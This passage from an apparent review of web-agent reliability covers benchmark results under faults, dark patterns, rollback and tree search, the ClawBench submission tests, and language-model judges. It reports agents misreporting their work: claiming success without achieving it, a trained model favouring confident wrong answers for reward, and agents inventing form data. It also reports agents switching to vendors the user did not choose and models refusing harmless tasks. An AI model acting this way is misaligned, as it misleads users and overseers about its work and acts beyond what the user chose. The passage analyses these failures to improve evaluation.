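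The table gives success rates with GPT-4o on WebArena, WebVoyager and REAL (a set of copies of popular sites). In the last column, the agent had instructions to refresh the page after a temporary error.

| Benchmark | No fault | Server error | Network error | Network error, told to refresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 12.4% | 5.3% | 3.7% | 7.1% |
| REAL | 17.0% | 7.1% | 4.5% | 3.6% |
| WebVoyager | 42.0% | 30% | 2% | 41% |

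Many agents gave up after a network error. On WebArena, agents declared the task impossible, and the average attempt fell from 12.6 steps to 3.2. Telling the agent to refresh the page almost eliminated the loss on WebVoyager, which suggests that it had failed more from giving up than from being unable to do the tasks. On REAL, the same instruction tripled the number of steps, but agents didn't complete more tasks.

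The third fault delayed the page's scripts by ten seconds, so buttons did nothing and images were missing. It made little difference on WebVoyager's live sites, which load many scripts, but hurt agents on the simpler copies. The agents that used Playwright got noticeably worse with delays above 5 seconds, while the one that used Selenium did so only above 30 seconds. Each agent ran on different sites, so the library may not be the reason.

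GPT-4o was an old model by late 2025, and these agents completed few tasks even without faults. The results are evidence that benchmarks on fast, stable sites overstate reliability, but weaker evidence of how much performance current agents would lose to faults.

### Interruptions and unreliable clicks

StressWeb found that altered layouts and code affected agents only moderately, and it also tested less predictable pages. In one condition, Bai and colleagues added pop-ups with varying messages and ways of closing them. In another, clicks and text entries failed at random 35% of the time. In two more, some buttons required a double click, with or without a notice saying so. The scores are averages over eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 149 tasks.

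| Condition | Checkpoints passed | Agents' steps | People's steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged site | 54% | 62 | 7.0 |
| Pop-ups | 43.0% | 73 | 9.7 |
| Actions that sometimes fail | 46.1% | 67 | 10.3 |
| Double click, with a notice | 31.3% | 87 | 7.8 |
| Double click, no notice | 26.2% | 91 | 7.7 |

People again passed every checkpoint, though pop-ups added about three steps. Agents took eleven more steps and still passed fewer checkpoints. Pop-ups lowered every model's score, by amounts ranging from 4.5 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 15.7 for GPT-5.2.

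The conditions that required double-clicks hurt agents' performance the most, although real sites rarely require them outside file lists and similar tools. Agents kept single-clicking, in one case repeating the same action 92 times in a row. They also claimed success up to 5.3 times as often as they achieved it. Random action failures hurt performance less, perhaps because repeating the action is the right response to them.

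### Cookie banners, pop-ups and designs that steer clicks

A cookie banner or an advert often loads after the rest of the page and covers what the agent was about to click. Jiang and colleagues give the example of the Forbes home page, where a late advert partly covers the article link, so a click meant for the article can open the advertiser's site.

The harness may also fail to report the interruption. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) describes tools that keep sending the agent the underlying page while a dialog or loading screen covers it. Observations that were outdated, invented or not tied to the right element accounted for 26.3% of the failures in that study, but the study does not attribute all of these to timing.

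Whether an agent can dismiss a pop-up depends on the choices the pop-up offers. Kara and colleagues found that agents usually coped with ordinary pop-ups that had a close button. But when a pop-up promised free bitcoin and had a large green button to accept, GPT-4o clicked the button in 97.3% of REAL's 112 tasks, and the most cautious of the three models tested did so in 86.6%. The button led to an unrelated site, where some agents continued the original task, for example by searching for a laptop.

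Legitimate businesses use subtler versions called dark patterns, designs that lead people into choices they didn't intend. A free-trial offer, for example, might have a bright button to continue and a tiny cross to close it. A 2024 review by the US Federal Trade Commission and its foreign counterparts found at least one possible dark pattern on nearly 76% of the sites and apps examined (cited in Ersoy, Lee and colleagues, 2025, *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*).

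Ersoy and colleagues built a shop, a news site, a streaming service and a health portal in which they could switch 14 dark patterns on and off. They tested six agents with models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When a page had one dark pattern, agents fell for it 41% of the time on average. The agents that were best at completing tasks were also the most susceptible, possibly because they more often got far enough to encounter the pattern. For example, the shop can add a warranty to the basket, which the agent then buys unless it removes it.

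An ordinary success rate can hide this kind of error, since the agent did buy the right water bottle. *DECEPTICON* (2025), another test of dark patterns, therefore scores whether an agent completes its task separately from whether it falls for the design.

In the study by Ersoy and colleagues, most agents completed fewer tasks and fell for more dark patterns when they received images of the page as well as text. Written warnings helped somewhat. The most effective were step-by-step instructions for avoiding one particular design, but these reduced susceptibility by only about 32% on average, and whoever writes them has to know in advance which design the agent will meet.

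## Going back, recovering, and how errors add up over many steps

An agent that has opened the seat plan for the £38 train instead of the £12 one has to return to the results and choose again. Many agents have an action equivalent to the browser's Back button. It returns the browser to the previous entry in its history but doesn't undo what the agent did on the way, and the earlier page may have changed since the agent left it.

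### What the Back button restores

Dihan, Hashem and colleagues (2025), in *WebOperator*, distinguish two kinds of state. Temporary state belongs to the open page and includes its DOM and scroll position. Persistent state includes data on the server, cookies and anything else the site has stored in the browser. Going back can wipe out temporary state that the agent still needs, while leaving in place persistent changes that it wants to undo. On the ticket site, for example:

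| What the agent has done | What may happen when it presses Back |
|---|---|
| Searched for trains, which a script listed below the form | The browser leaves the ticket page altogether |
| Filled in the form and opened a seat plan | The form comes back complete, partly filled in or empty |
| Spent half an hour comparing trains | The site has ended the session and asks the agent to log in |
| Reserved a seat | The earlier page appears, but the server still holds the seat |

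The first case is common in single-page applications, which load one HTML page and then use scripts to replace its contents. Developers can make the script add a browser history entry whenever the view changes, so that Back returns to the previous view. Otherwise, the browser treats the search, filters and results as one page, and Back skips over them.

Whether form entries survive going back depends on the browser and the site. A browser may keep the whole page in memory and restore it exactly, or it may load the page again. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested whether three browsers recovered unsaved drafts. In one set-up, reopening a closed tab restored the contents of a plain text box, but the same browser lost the contents of a rich-text editor. An agent that has gone back therefore needs to check every field again, because the number of passengers, for example, may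 have returned to 1.

To reverse a change on the server, the agent has to take another action, such as releasing a reserved seat. *Task-State Governance* (2026) calls such changes compensatable; for example, an agent can send a cancellation after a mistaken notification. It classes other changes as irreversible, such as completing a financial settlement. Restoring the old state can also do damage if someone else has made changes in the meantime. When Waghmare and Sufi undid an edit by restoring a saved copy of the whole file, they also erased another writer's later work.

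A model that only reads can return to an earlier page by requesting its address again, which costs a little time and some tokens.

### How small error rates multiply

A simple model gives a rough idea of what unrepaired errors cost. Suppose that a task has *n* steps, that each succeeds with probability *p* regardless of the others, and that one failed step ruins the task. The chance of completing it is:

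*P* = *p*ⁿ

An agent that gets 98% of its steps right would complete a fifty-step task 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36% of the time. If it repairs half of its errors, only 1% of its steps do lasting damage. The effective rate is then 99%, and the chance of success rises to 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61%. In general, if the agent repairs a share *r* of its errors:

*P* = [1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)]ⁿ

| Effective success rate per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
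|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 82% | 36% | 13% | 0.2% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% | 74% |

The formula leaves out the extra steps an agent takes to fix mistakes. It also treats every step as essential, although an agent can often take a wrong step without harming the result.

In *Back to Basics*, Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) compared the formula with real attempts. They built 65 connected websites and wrote 369 tasks, each a chain of one or more labelled skills. A skill, such as setting a filter, may take several clicks. Ten agents based on small open models completed 62% of the single-skill tasks on average. On longer chains of n skills, their average success rate stayed within 3.8 percentage points of 0.62ⁿ, which is 38% for two skills and 24% for three.

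A single weak skill can limit how often an agent completes a whole chain of steps. These agents passed only 12.4% of the parts that required dragging, such as moving a slider or drawing a signature, compared with 38.0% for the next-weakest group of skills. In 72% of the failed drags, the agent reached the right slider or canvas but went wrong during the movement or just after it.

Improving a model's individual skills did not automatically make it better at full tasks. Pham-Dinh and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters on single skills, which raised its success rate on those skills from 55.3% to 80.3% on websites outside its training. Its success rate on full tasks barely changed, from 38.7% to 39.2%, because it often stopped too early. When they added a planner that gave the trained model one short instruction at a time, it completed 58.1% of full tasks. Both the planner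 and the training helped, since the planner with an untrained model completed 45.2%.

### When errors are not independent

The match with *p*ⁿ holds for an average over many agents and tasks, and does not show that errors are independent. Suppose an agent gets 99.8% of its steps right on familiar sites and 96.2% on unfamiliar ones, and does half of its tasks on each. Its overall rate is still 98%, but it completes 90% of fifty-step tasks on the familiar sites and 14% on the unfamiliar ones, for an average of 52% instead of 36%. The agent completes more tasks at the same overall error rate because its errors are concentrated in fewer tasks.

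Retries also help less when errors cluster. If every task had a 36% chance of success, three independent attempts would give a 74% chance of at least one success. On the unfamiliar sites in this example, three attempts would give only 37%. A second attempt helps when the first failed by bad luck, but an agent that misunderstands a site is likely to misunderstand it again.

An early mistake, such as choosing the wrong station, can also make correct later steps useless. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) analysed 47 failed attempts by coding agents and found that the step that decided the failure came a median of 28% of the way through. In four attempts, it came within the first five steps. Coding agents mostly work with files and commands, so this step could come earlier or later for web agents.

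In a loop, one failed action leads directly to another, so the errors are not independent. In *WebArena-Pro* (2026), eight models attempted 300 tasks each, and 52.2% of the failed runs reached the limit of 50 steps. An agent might search for the wrong item repeatedly until it had no steps left for the rest of the task. *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026) also identifies search loops as a recurring failure, along with stopping at a partial answer. Han found with WebFovea that telling the model nothing has changed may not break a loop.

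### Searching several paths

Instead of committing to one action at each step, an agent can try several and continue from the most promising result. Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024), in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, applied this idea to realistic websites. Their method treats the site as a tree in which each state of a page is a node and each action is a branch:

1. The harness takes the most promising state from a queue and returns the browser to it. The search begins with the current page.
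2. A model scores the state from 0 to 1, based on the task and the screenshots so far.
3. If the score passes a threshold, or the search has already covered 20 states, the agent goes to the best state found and the search ends.
4. Otherwise, the agent proposes five actions. The harness tries each one, adds the resulting states to the queue, and goes back to the first step.

With GPT-4o, this search raised the success rate on VisualWebArena, a companion to WebArena with tasks that involve images, from 18.9% to 26.4%. On WebArena, it raised the rate by 28% in relative terms, to 19.2%. The agent could take at most five actions in each attempt, while an agent without search scored only 19.8% on VisualWebArena with up to 30, so the gain did not come from longer attempts. But the method used far more computation, because the agent generated 20 model replies to choose five candidate actions at each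 state from which the search branched.

The first step works only if the harness can return to an earlier state. According to Dihan and colleagues, the search by Koh and colleagues did this by resetting the site and replaying the actions that led to the chosen state. Researchers can reset their own copy of a shop's site, but an agent can't reset a railway's booking system. If the agent buys the £38 ticket while exploring one branch of the search, it can't go on to explore the £12 option as though it had bought nothing.

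Many actions are hard to reverse. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools that agents use to operate software into five classes of reversibility. Of the 203 tools outside the most reversible class, they placed 115 in the least reversible one. These labels are drafts. When one of the researchers reviewed 148 of the tools with help from AI, the new rating matched the draft for only 75. Nearly all the others were rated less reversible, so the draft labels don't seem to exaggerate the problem.

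Dihan and colleagues designed WebOperator to search only among states it can return to. Before an action, a simple rule flags clicks that might make a permanent change, including those on most buttons. Afterwards, the harness inspects the browser's request. A GET request normally only fetches data, while POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE requests usually change it. If the action did change something, the harness discards all earlier states and starts a new search tree from the current page. The rule for flagging clicks is cautious, and only about 37% of the actions it flagged made such a change.

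To go back, the harness loads the nearest earlier address that reliably produces the same page, then repeats any remaining actions in a second tab. It compares the page with a saved record before each action and abandons the attempt if they differ, leaving the original tab unchanged.

Dihan and colleagues added these parts one after another on a set of 155 WebArena tasks, using GPT-4o throughout:

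| Version | Success rate | Average actions generated |
|---|---|---|
| One proposed action at a time, with invalid ones filtered out | 53.6% | 8.7 |
| Several varied proposals per step, no tree search | 54.8% | 25.3 |
| Plain tree search added | 51.6% | 24.8 |
| Checks for permanent changes and reliable addresses added | 51.6% | 27.1 |
| Better rules for choosing the next action added | 58.7% | 29.7 |
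| Trial run in a second tab added | 60.0% | 31.3 |

Plain tree search solved five fewer tasks than the version without it. The largest improvement came with rules that favour reversible actions early and postpone risky ones. This suggests that going back helps only if the agent also chooses well where to go next. The full system solved ten more tasks than the agent that proposed one action at a time, but generated 3.6 times as many actions. With only 155 tasks, the smaller differences could be due to chance.

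The system completed 54.6% of tasks on the full WebArena benchmark. ScribeAgent had reached 53.0% without tree search, so a good agent that follows a single path can do almost as well.

### Rollback and new plans

Rollback costs less because the agent follows a single path and returns only when something seems wrong. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Web Agents with Explicit Rollback Mechanisms*, had a model judge the page after every action and decide whether to continue. If it decided against continuing, it chose an earlier step, and the browser loaded the address recorded there. The agent could therefore jump back several pages at once. The researchers compared this with ordinary browsing and with a best-first search like the one by Koh and colleagues:

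| Model and test | Ordinary browsing | Best-first search | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, Mind2Web-Live | 20.9% | 21.2% | 24.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, Mind2Web-Live | 24.5% | 23.8% | 27.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, WebVoyager | 38.1% | 39.8% | 44.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, WebVoyager | 49.6% | 48.0% | 51.9% |

Rollback scored 2 to 6 points higher than ordinary browsing, with about the same number of steps. The smallest gain is within the variation between runs. The step counts also leave out the extra judgement the model has to make after every action. Like the Back button, loading an old address may not restore form entries or a view that has no address of its own, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it can't reverse permanent changes.

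How far back an agent goes matters too. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) had a computer-use model retry OSWorld tasks it had failed, resuming from different points in the failed attempt. When the model had only a few retries, resuming partway through worked better than starting over. The advantage shrank with more retries, because repeated fresh starts also produced successes. The researchers restored the earlier state for the model, so the results show the value of perfect recovery.

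In a further experiment, Bang and colleagues put agents into a wrong state and let them continue as usual, and the agents seldom recovered. When a model was specifically asked to restore a given earlier state, it succeeded more than ten times as often, though a poor attempt could make matters worse. A screen can look the same as before while a hidden setting has changed, so the researchers replayed the remaining actions of a successful attempt and counted the state as restored only if those actions still completed the task.

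Replanning changes what the agent intends to do next but leaves the page as it is. In a study Aghzal and colleagues presented at the ACL conference in 2026, a model wrote a list of sub-goals and tried to complete them one by one. If it repeatedly failed at one, it could revise the remaining sub-goals or write a new list, but only once. Replanning considerably improved GPT-5-nano's results but barely helped Gemini 2.5 Flash. The revised plans matched human plans less closely than the originals did, but the agent completed more of their sub-goals, possibly because it had by then seen how the site worked.

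### Where attempts go wrong

These small models failed most tasks even with a good plan. Aghzal and colleagues also gave them plans based on experts' annotations for 104 tasks on live sites, with an average of about three sub-goals. GPT-5-nano completed 36.4% of the tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 29.2%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash 17.3%.

About a third (34.2%) of GPT-5-nano's actions left the page unchanged, and 32.0% of its attempts to go directly to a URL led to pages that did not exist. Repeating the same action more than three times accounted for 10.4% of its failures. When the model had to write out the whole action, including the target, 34.0% of its actions were invalid, compared with 2.0% when it chose from a numbered list. GPT-5-nano also judged whether tasks had succeeded, although the researchers checked some of its verdicts by hand.

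In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Chung, Byun and colleagues (2026) studied a wider range of agents. They built ten websites that automatically record what each action achieves, such as opening a product page or setting a filter, and generated 1,800 tasks. Each task has exactly one correct item, and many include decoys that look identical to it in a list. The differences, such as the seller, appear only on the items' own pages.

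| Agent | Tasks completed | Found the right item | Finished the task after finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 34.4% | 43.3% | 78.6% |
| Fara-7B | 35.7% | 47.3% | 75.0% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 37.1% | 49.2% | 73.9% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 58.2% | 66.3% | 86.7% |
| OpenAI's agent with GPT-5.4 | 82.7% | 89.4% | 92.4% |
| Anthropic's agent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.3% | 91.0% | 93.7% |

The three small agents have similar overall scores but different weaknesses. UI-TARS found the right item more often than GUI-Owl but was worse at finishing the task. Every agent failed more tasks by not finding the item than by mishandling it afterwards. This is consistent with Aghzal and colleagues' findings, because they count the clicks and searches used to find something as execution.

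Even agents with high scores differed in which skills they were good at. On a question-and-answer site, Anthropic's agent was 30 percentage points more likely than OpenAI's to navigate between pages when a task required it, but 6.7 points less likely to open an item's own page.

Chung and colleagues looked for the step that decided a failure by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task and finding the last state that both had reached. In some failed attempts, the agent then took a wrong action, most often opening the wrong item. GUI-Owl also made mistakes using filters in 31% of cases.

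Others completed the final action too early, usually without opening an item's page or looking at alternatives. The small agents had skipped a search in 10% to 16% of these cases, and the two strongest agents in 1% to 3%. In a third group, the agent kept going after it was ready to finish. OpenAI's agent spent 64% of these extra actions opening more items, while GUI-Owl and Fara spent 48% of theirs moving between pages.

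The comparison shows where two attempts diverged, which isn't always where the mistake occurred, because more than one route can lead to the right item. The sites also had no slow-loading or changing content, so the failures might be distributed differently on live sites.

More decoys widened the gap between agents. With three decoys instead of one, the two strongest agents kept about 90% of their success at finding the right item, while the others lost between 26% and 49% of theirs. A strong agent may therefore look only slightly better than a weak one on an easy task, and the difference becomes clear when they have to compare several plausible choices.

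### Tasks with hundreds of steps

The longest tasks test whether an agent can keep track of all the requirements as well as perform each step. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from the research group XLANG Lab and its collaborators, has 108 tasks that involve desktop applications and 31 purpose-built websites, including email, banking and team chat. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per task when it performed one action at a time, compared with about 30 steps on the original OSWorld.

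The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8 with several actions per step, completed 20.6% of the tasks at an average cost of about $72 each. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% at about $26 each. The tests date from June 2026, before the release of the models that did best in Artificial Analysis's office tests.

Length alone could account for a drop of this size. The leading models complete 79% to 83% of the original OSWorld tasks. If they made independent errors at the same rate on tasks 10.6 times as long, they would complete 8% to 14%. Opus 4.7 completed 13.9% of the new tasks when taking one action at a time. The match may be partly luck, because the new tasks also differ in kind.

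The partial scores show that Opus 4.7's errors were not independent. Tasks have 27 checkpoints on average, and Opus earned 49.1% of the available credit. If it had an even chance of passing each checkpoint, independently of the others, it would almost never pass all 27. It passed every checkpoint in about one task in seven, so its errors were concentrated in particular tasks.

The researchers examined the attempts and found that agents mostly handled basic clicking and coding well, but forgot requirements, missed new information, guessed when they should have asked the user, and submitted work without checking it. In one task, an agent was processing purchase orders when a chat message changed one of the rules. A later message changed the budget and the permitted suppliers. The agent kept working from the earlier information. In another task, an agent compared expense claims with bank records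 and submitted the report, but left some fields wrong and some documents incomplete.

Recovery and repair together took up less than 7% of each model's activity, a small share for agents that left most tasks incomplete. Extra effort also led to more partial progress than finished work. Opus 4.8 used about six times as many output tokens as GPT-5.5, but its partial score was only about 5 points higher.

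Success fell as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, but none that take more than 163 minutes. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, similarly found that agents' success on software tasks depends mainly on how long the tasks take people.

The relationship was weaker in *OSWorld 2.0*. Agents averaged less than 30% of the credit on 76.3% of the tasks that take people over two hours, and on 44.4% of those that take under half an hour. They averaged more than 70% on only 11.1% of the short tasks. Some short tasks depend on timing or on checking a result by eye, which people find easy. In a travel-booking task, for example, an agent missed the close button of an advert that kept moving around the page.

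## Submitting, being blocked and judging when the task is done

An agent that has found the £12 train and filled in the passengers' details still has to press "Buy". The site may respond with a confirmation, an error, a CAPTCHA or a request for a code from the bank, and the agent then has to work out whether it has bought the tickets. Researchers seldom test this stage on live sites, because every success would place a real order. *ClawBench*, published in April 2026, avoids the problem by letting agents do everything except send the last request.

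### 153 tasks with the last request blocked

The benchmark has 153 everyday tasks on 144 live platforms, such as ordering food, booking appointments, applying for jobs and requesting insurance quotes. For each task, a person first completed the process and identified the one server request that would make the submission final. When an agent sends that request, the harness records its contents and blocks it. All other traffic goes through, so the agent still faces the site's real pages, logins and checks. The researchers left out tasks that they couldn't make safe by blocking a single request, and tasks with strict identity checks, such as a compulsory phone code.

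Each agent received an invented user's address, CV and email account, and was told that the user had authorised every step. It had 30 minutes per task. A judge based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compared the agent's attempt with the person's, using video, screenshots, network traffic, and the agent's messages and actions.

| Model | Tasks completed | Median browser tool calls | Median time | Average cost per task |
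|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | 61 | 9.9 min | $7.51 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 26.1% | 37 | 10.4 min | $1.02 |
| GLM-5 | 24.2% | 61 | 28.9 min | $0.64 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.0% | 60 | 12.0 min | $1.55 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.3% | 63 | 9.6 min | $1.68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.8% | 39 | 15.5 min | $3.34 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.5% | 4 | 3.3 min | $1.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 3.3% | 16 | 7.6 min | $0.11 |

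People took a median of 4.4 minutes per task. All eight models failed the same 68 tasks (44% of the total), and there was no task that all eight completed. Sonnet completed 62% of the shopping tasks but none of the eight job-search tasks. All these models are older than the ones that led Artificial Analysis's office tests, so the scores don't show what the best agents of late 2026 could do.

An agent could pass without sending the final request. The percentages amount to about 215 passes in 1,224 attempts, but only 111 attempts triggered the block, so at least 104 passes came from attempts that didn't trigger it. The rules allow some of these passes, such as when an agent does everything correctly until the site requires a phone number it doesn't have.

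### Stopping before the last button

Among attempts that got under way, failures typically took more tool calls than successes. Sonnet made a median of 120 calls when it failed and 64 when it succeeded, while Gemini 3 Flash made 74 and 45. Sonnet's longest failure took 354. Agents often spent the extra calls retrying at a bot check, observing the same page again, or trying repeatedly to reach the final step. But when the researchers included attempts that barely started, Sonnet's typical failure was shorter than its typical success, at 9.0 minutes compared with 11.6.

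Six of the eight models had many failures at the final confirmation, where the agent reached the last step but didn't send the request. The researchers call this last-mile hesitation. They also read 26 of Sonnet's failures closely and tagged each with one or more causes:

| Cause | Failures |
|---|---|
| A bot check blocked the agent | 8 |
| The agent stopped just before submitting | 7 |
| The agent got stuck at login or sign-up | 5 |
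| The agent chose the wrong version of a product | 4 |
| The agent kept acting on a changing page without progress | 3 |
| The agent invented details for the form | 2 |

"Hesitation" implies that the model could have pressed the button but held back, and the records don't show this. In the paper's main example, Sonnet had to buy a cleanser and a serum from the skincare shop Soko Glam. It added both to the basket, went to the checkout and was halfway through typing the street address when the attempt ended. The checkout page had already sent a request with the address and phone number empty, and the harness recognised it as the final one. According to the paper, an attempt ends when the harness catches the final request, so the harness may have stopped Sonnet while it was still filling in the form. Other attempts stopped at the last step because the site required billing details or a code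 from an email.

*ClawBench* reports that some models refused harmless tasks with real consequences on safety grounds, but it doesn't give the number of refusals. The instructions gave the agent passwords and personal documents and told it never to ask for confirmation. A model trained to check with the user before spending money or signing in might stop instead. The benchmark scores this as a failure. That is reasonable for measuring whether the user gets the order, but it is weak evidence of whether the model can fill in a checkout form.

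### What explains GPT-5.4's 6.5%

GPT-5.4's score is the hardest to interpret. The model ended 85 of its 153 attempts itself. Its median attempt had four browser tool calls and no outgoing web requests, so it apparently never loaded a page in at least half of its attempts. Its 10 successes are at least 13% of the attempts in which it did load one. At least one of the attempts it ended, on the scheduling site Doodle, was long.

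All eight models ran in the same harness, OpenClaw, with the same instructions. A shared harness makes the comparison consistent but may suit some models better than others, and the researchers say their scores measure each model within that set-up. Other results suggest that GPT-5.4 can operate pages much better than its 6.5% score on *ClawBench* implies. OpenAI's own agent with GPT-5.4 completed over 80% of the tasks on Chung and colleagues' purpose-built websites. It finished less than 3 points behind Anthropic's agent with Sonnet 4.6, compared with a 27-point gap between the two models on *ClawBench*.

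Another possible reason is that the model was more willing to start on the purpose-built sites, which had no bot checks and didn't ask the agent to use someone's password or card on a real business's site. Poor communication with the harness and a refusal to begin would both produce short attempts with no page loads. Running the same tasks with GPT-5.4 in a second harness, and counting the refusals, would separate the two explanations. The paper reports neither, so the 6.5% shows mainly that this combination of model, harness and instructions rarely got started.

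### Sites that block automation

Sites tend to check for bots at sign-in and submission because spammers and fraudsters also automate those steps. Agents are often easy to recognise. In *ClawBench*'s logs, they left 3 to 16 milliseconds between key presses, compared with 191 to 271 for people, and produced no continuous mouse movement. A site can respond with a CAPTCHA, refuse to load the page or quietly reject the submission.

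The researchers examined 40 of the hardest tasks and found that bot checks blocked agents on Instacart, Zillow, Indeed and several other sites. One task was to find a one-bedroom apartment in Toronto on Zillow and apply to rent it. GLM-5 reached a dialog asking it to confirm that it was human, correctly identified this as bot protection, and could not continue. It then went to a different rental site and stopped after typing a search. In other attempts, agents that should have ordered through Uber Eats used DoorDash or SkipTheDishes instead. Outside a test, such a switch could be worse than failing, because the user would have an order with a company they hadn't chosen.

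When a site blocks an agent before it reaches the form, the run doesn't test whether the agent can operate the page. The people who prepared the tasks had completed all of them, so the sites were not broken. *ClawBench* still counts an unsolved CAPTCHA as a failure. Its rules are more lenient towards an agent that stops at a phone check, although in both cases the site requires something the agent can't provide.

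In the sample of Sonnet's failures, bot checks stopped the agent in 8 of 26. If that rate held across all 102 failures, bot checks would account for about 31 of them, and excluding those tasks would raise Sonnet's score from 33% to about 42%. The researchers didn't describe the sample as random, and some of the blocked attempts might have failed anyway. Even so, blocking seems to explain a substantial minority of the failures, but most of the gap between Sonnet's score here and its scores on other benchmarks must have other causes.

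Some studies remove blocked tasks before scoring. *FocusMem* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tests a form of memory for agents, kept 266 of Online-Mind2Web's 300 tasks after excluding those behind CAPTCHAs or other human verification. Excluding blocked tasks is better for comparing how well agents operate pages, while *ClawBench*'s method is better for estimating how often a user would get the task done. If a site's owner has decided not to admit automated visitors, the agent should stop and tell the user, but neither scoring method gives it credit for doing so.

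### Reporting success without achieving it

Suppose an agent presses "Buy" to order tickets and the bank asks for a code. If the agent takes the click as proof of purchase, it will report that the tickets are booked, and the user may discover the mistake only at the station. This error is called false completion. Skyvern saw it on Web Bench when CAPTCHAs interrupted a submission. It also happens when the site presents no obstacle. In office tests by Artificial Analysis, models reported 349 of 400 finished but flawed attempts as done.

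The case that *ClawBench* presents as false completion is less clear. Sonnet had to order a Big Mac and a 20-piece box of McNuggets on DoorDash with the fastest delivery. It put both in the basket, wrote "Both items are correct" and reached the checkout, but never placed a valid order. Its remark was about the basket, so this is more clearly an unfinished order than a false report. The judge also objected that Sonnet had chosen a single 20-piece item, apparently because the person in the reference attempt had bought two boxes of ten.

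*When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail*, a workshop paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, shows how training can make the problem worse. Its tasks involve gathering several facts from different pages, with no forms to submit. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model with rewards for correct facts, the right answer format and productive tool use, then tested it on 150 questions. They counted a task as finished if the agent gave a readable final answer, whether or not it was correct.

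| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Finished | 50.7% | 96.0% |
| Entirely correct | 22.0% | 33.3% |
| Entirely correct, as a share of finished answers | 43% | 35% |

Training produced more correct answers but also raised the number of finished answers with at least one error from 43 to 94. Users had less reason to trust an answer from the trained model than one from the original.

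The rewards help explain why, since one answer earned 0.8 points with no correct content, and giving no answer would have incurred a larger penalty. The trained model was asked to list the Angry Birds animated series from 2022 to 2024, and it stopped after finding two of seven items, with more than half of its permitted rounds unused. A version trained only on human-verified tasks found the separate submission deadlines for a conference's eight tracks, but gave 21 October for all of them. A different language model marked the answers, so the exact percentages depend on that model's judgement.

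A similar reward could affect agents that submit forms. If an agent gets the same reward for reaching a confirmation message as for placing a correct order, it has little reason to check the order before reporting success. The paper didn't test this.

### Judging whether an attempt succeeded

Researchers who use a language model as a judge risk accepting the same false reports. In *AGENTREWARDBENCH*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) tested 12 such judges on 1,302 trajectories from five benchmarks. Experts had labelled each trajectory for success, side effects such as buying an unwanted product, and repeated actions. Two experts who labelled the same set agreed on success 89.3% of the time.

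The researchers mainly measured precision, the share of attempts a judge called successful that the experts also called successful. No judge exceeded 70%, so at least three in ten of the successes that each judge reported were failures. The benchmarks' own fixed rules were more precise, at 83.8%, but recognised only 55.9% of the real successes. One rule rejected a full sentence that correctly named Acadia National Park because it accepted only the park's name. These are the success rates on WebArena tasks according to each method:

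| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o as judge | Fixed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The judging method can change which agent ranks higher. Both the GPT-4o judge and the fixed rules ranked Qwen2.5-VL above the GPT-4o agent, but the experts scored the GPT-4o agent 9 points higher.

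Judges often made mistakes by relying on the agent's account of what it had done. In one task, an agent repeatedly failed to filter a list by an identifier but wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and passed the attempt. In another, a user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon on the box. The agent truthfully reported that it had added Cocoa Puffs to the basket, but the judge concluded that it had bought them.

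Judges were much worse at noticing side effects. When Lù and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini as a judge, only about 7% of its side-effect warnings were correct. When it worked from the final screenshot, it also missed two-thirds of the real side effects. This is a serious weakness for state-changing tasks, because an agent can place the right order and also sign the user up for something else.

These judges used models from 2024 and early 2025, and later ones agree with people more often. But agreement can look high when nearly every attempt fails. *ClawBench*'s judge agreed with people on 93.5% of Sonnet's attempts and 85.0% of GPT-5.4's. For Sonnet, the judge passed 51 attempts and people passed 53, and the published percentages imply that 47 of these were the same. For GPT-5.4, the judge passed 10 and people passed 13, and the percentages imply that none were the same. A judge that failed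 every GPT-5.4 attempt would have agreed with people 91.5% of the time. GPT-5.4's score is low by either count, but the judge's verdicts don't show which tasks the model could do.

### When a wrong form goes through

Two attempts that *ClawBench* counted as successes contained false information. On a form for the charity Make-A-Wish, Sonnet entered a phone number that wasn't in the user's data. On Insurify, a US site that compares car insurance, the form rejected the user's Toronto postal code, so Qwen 3.5 entered one from New York. It reached the quotes page, and the judge praised the result. The user was fictional, but a real person would have received quotes based on the wrong address.

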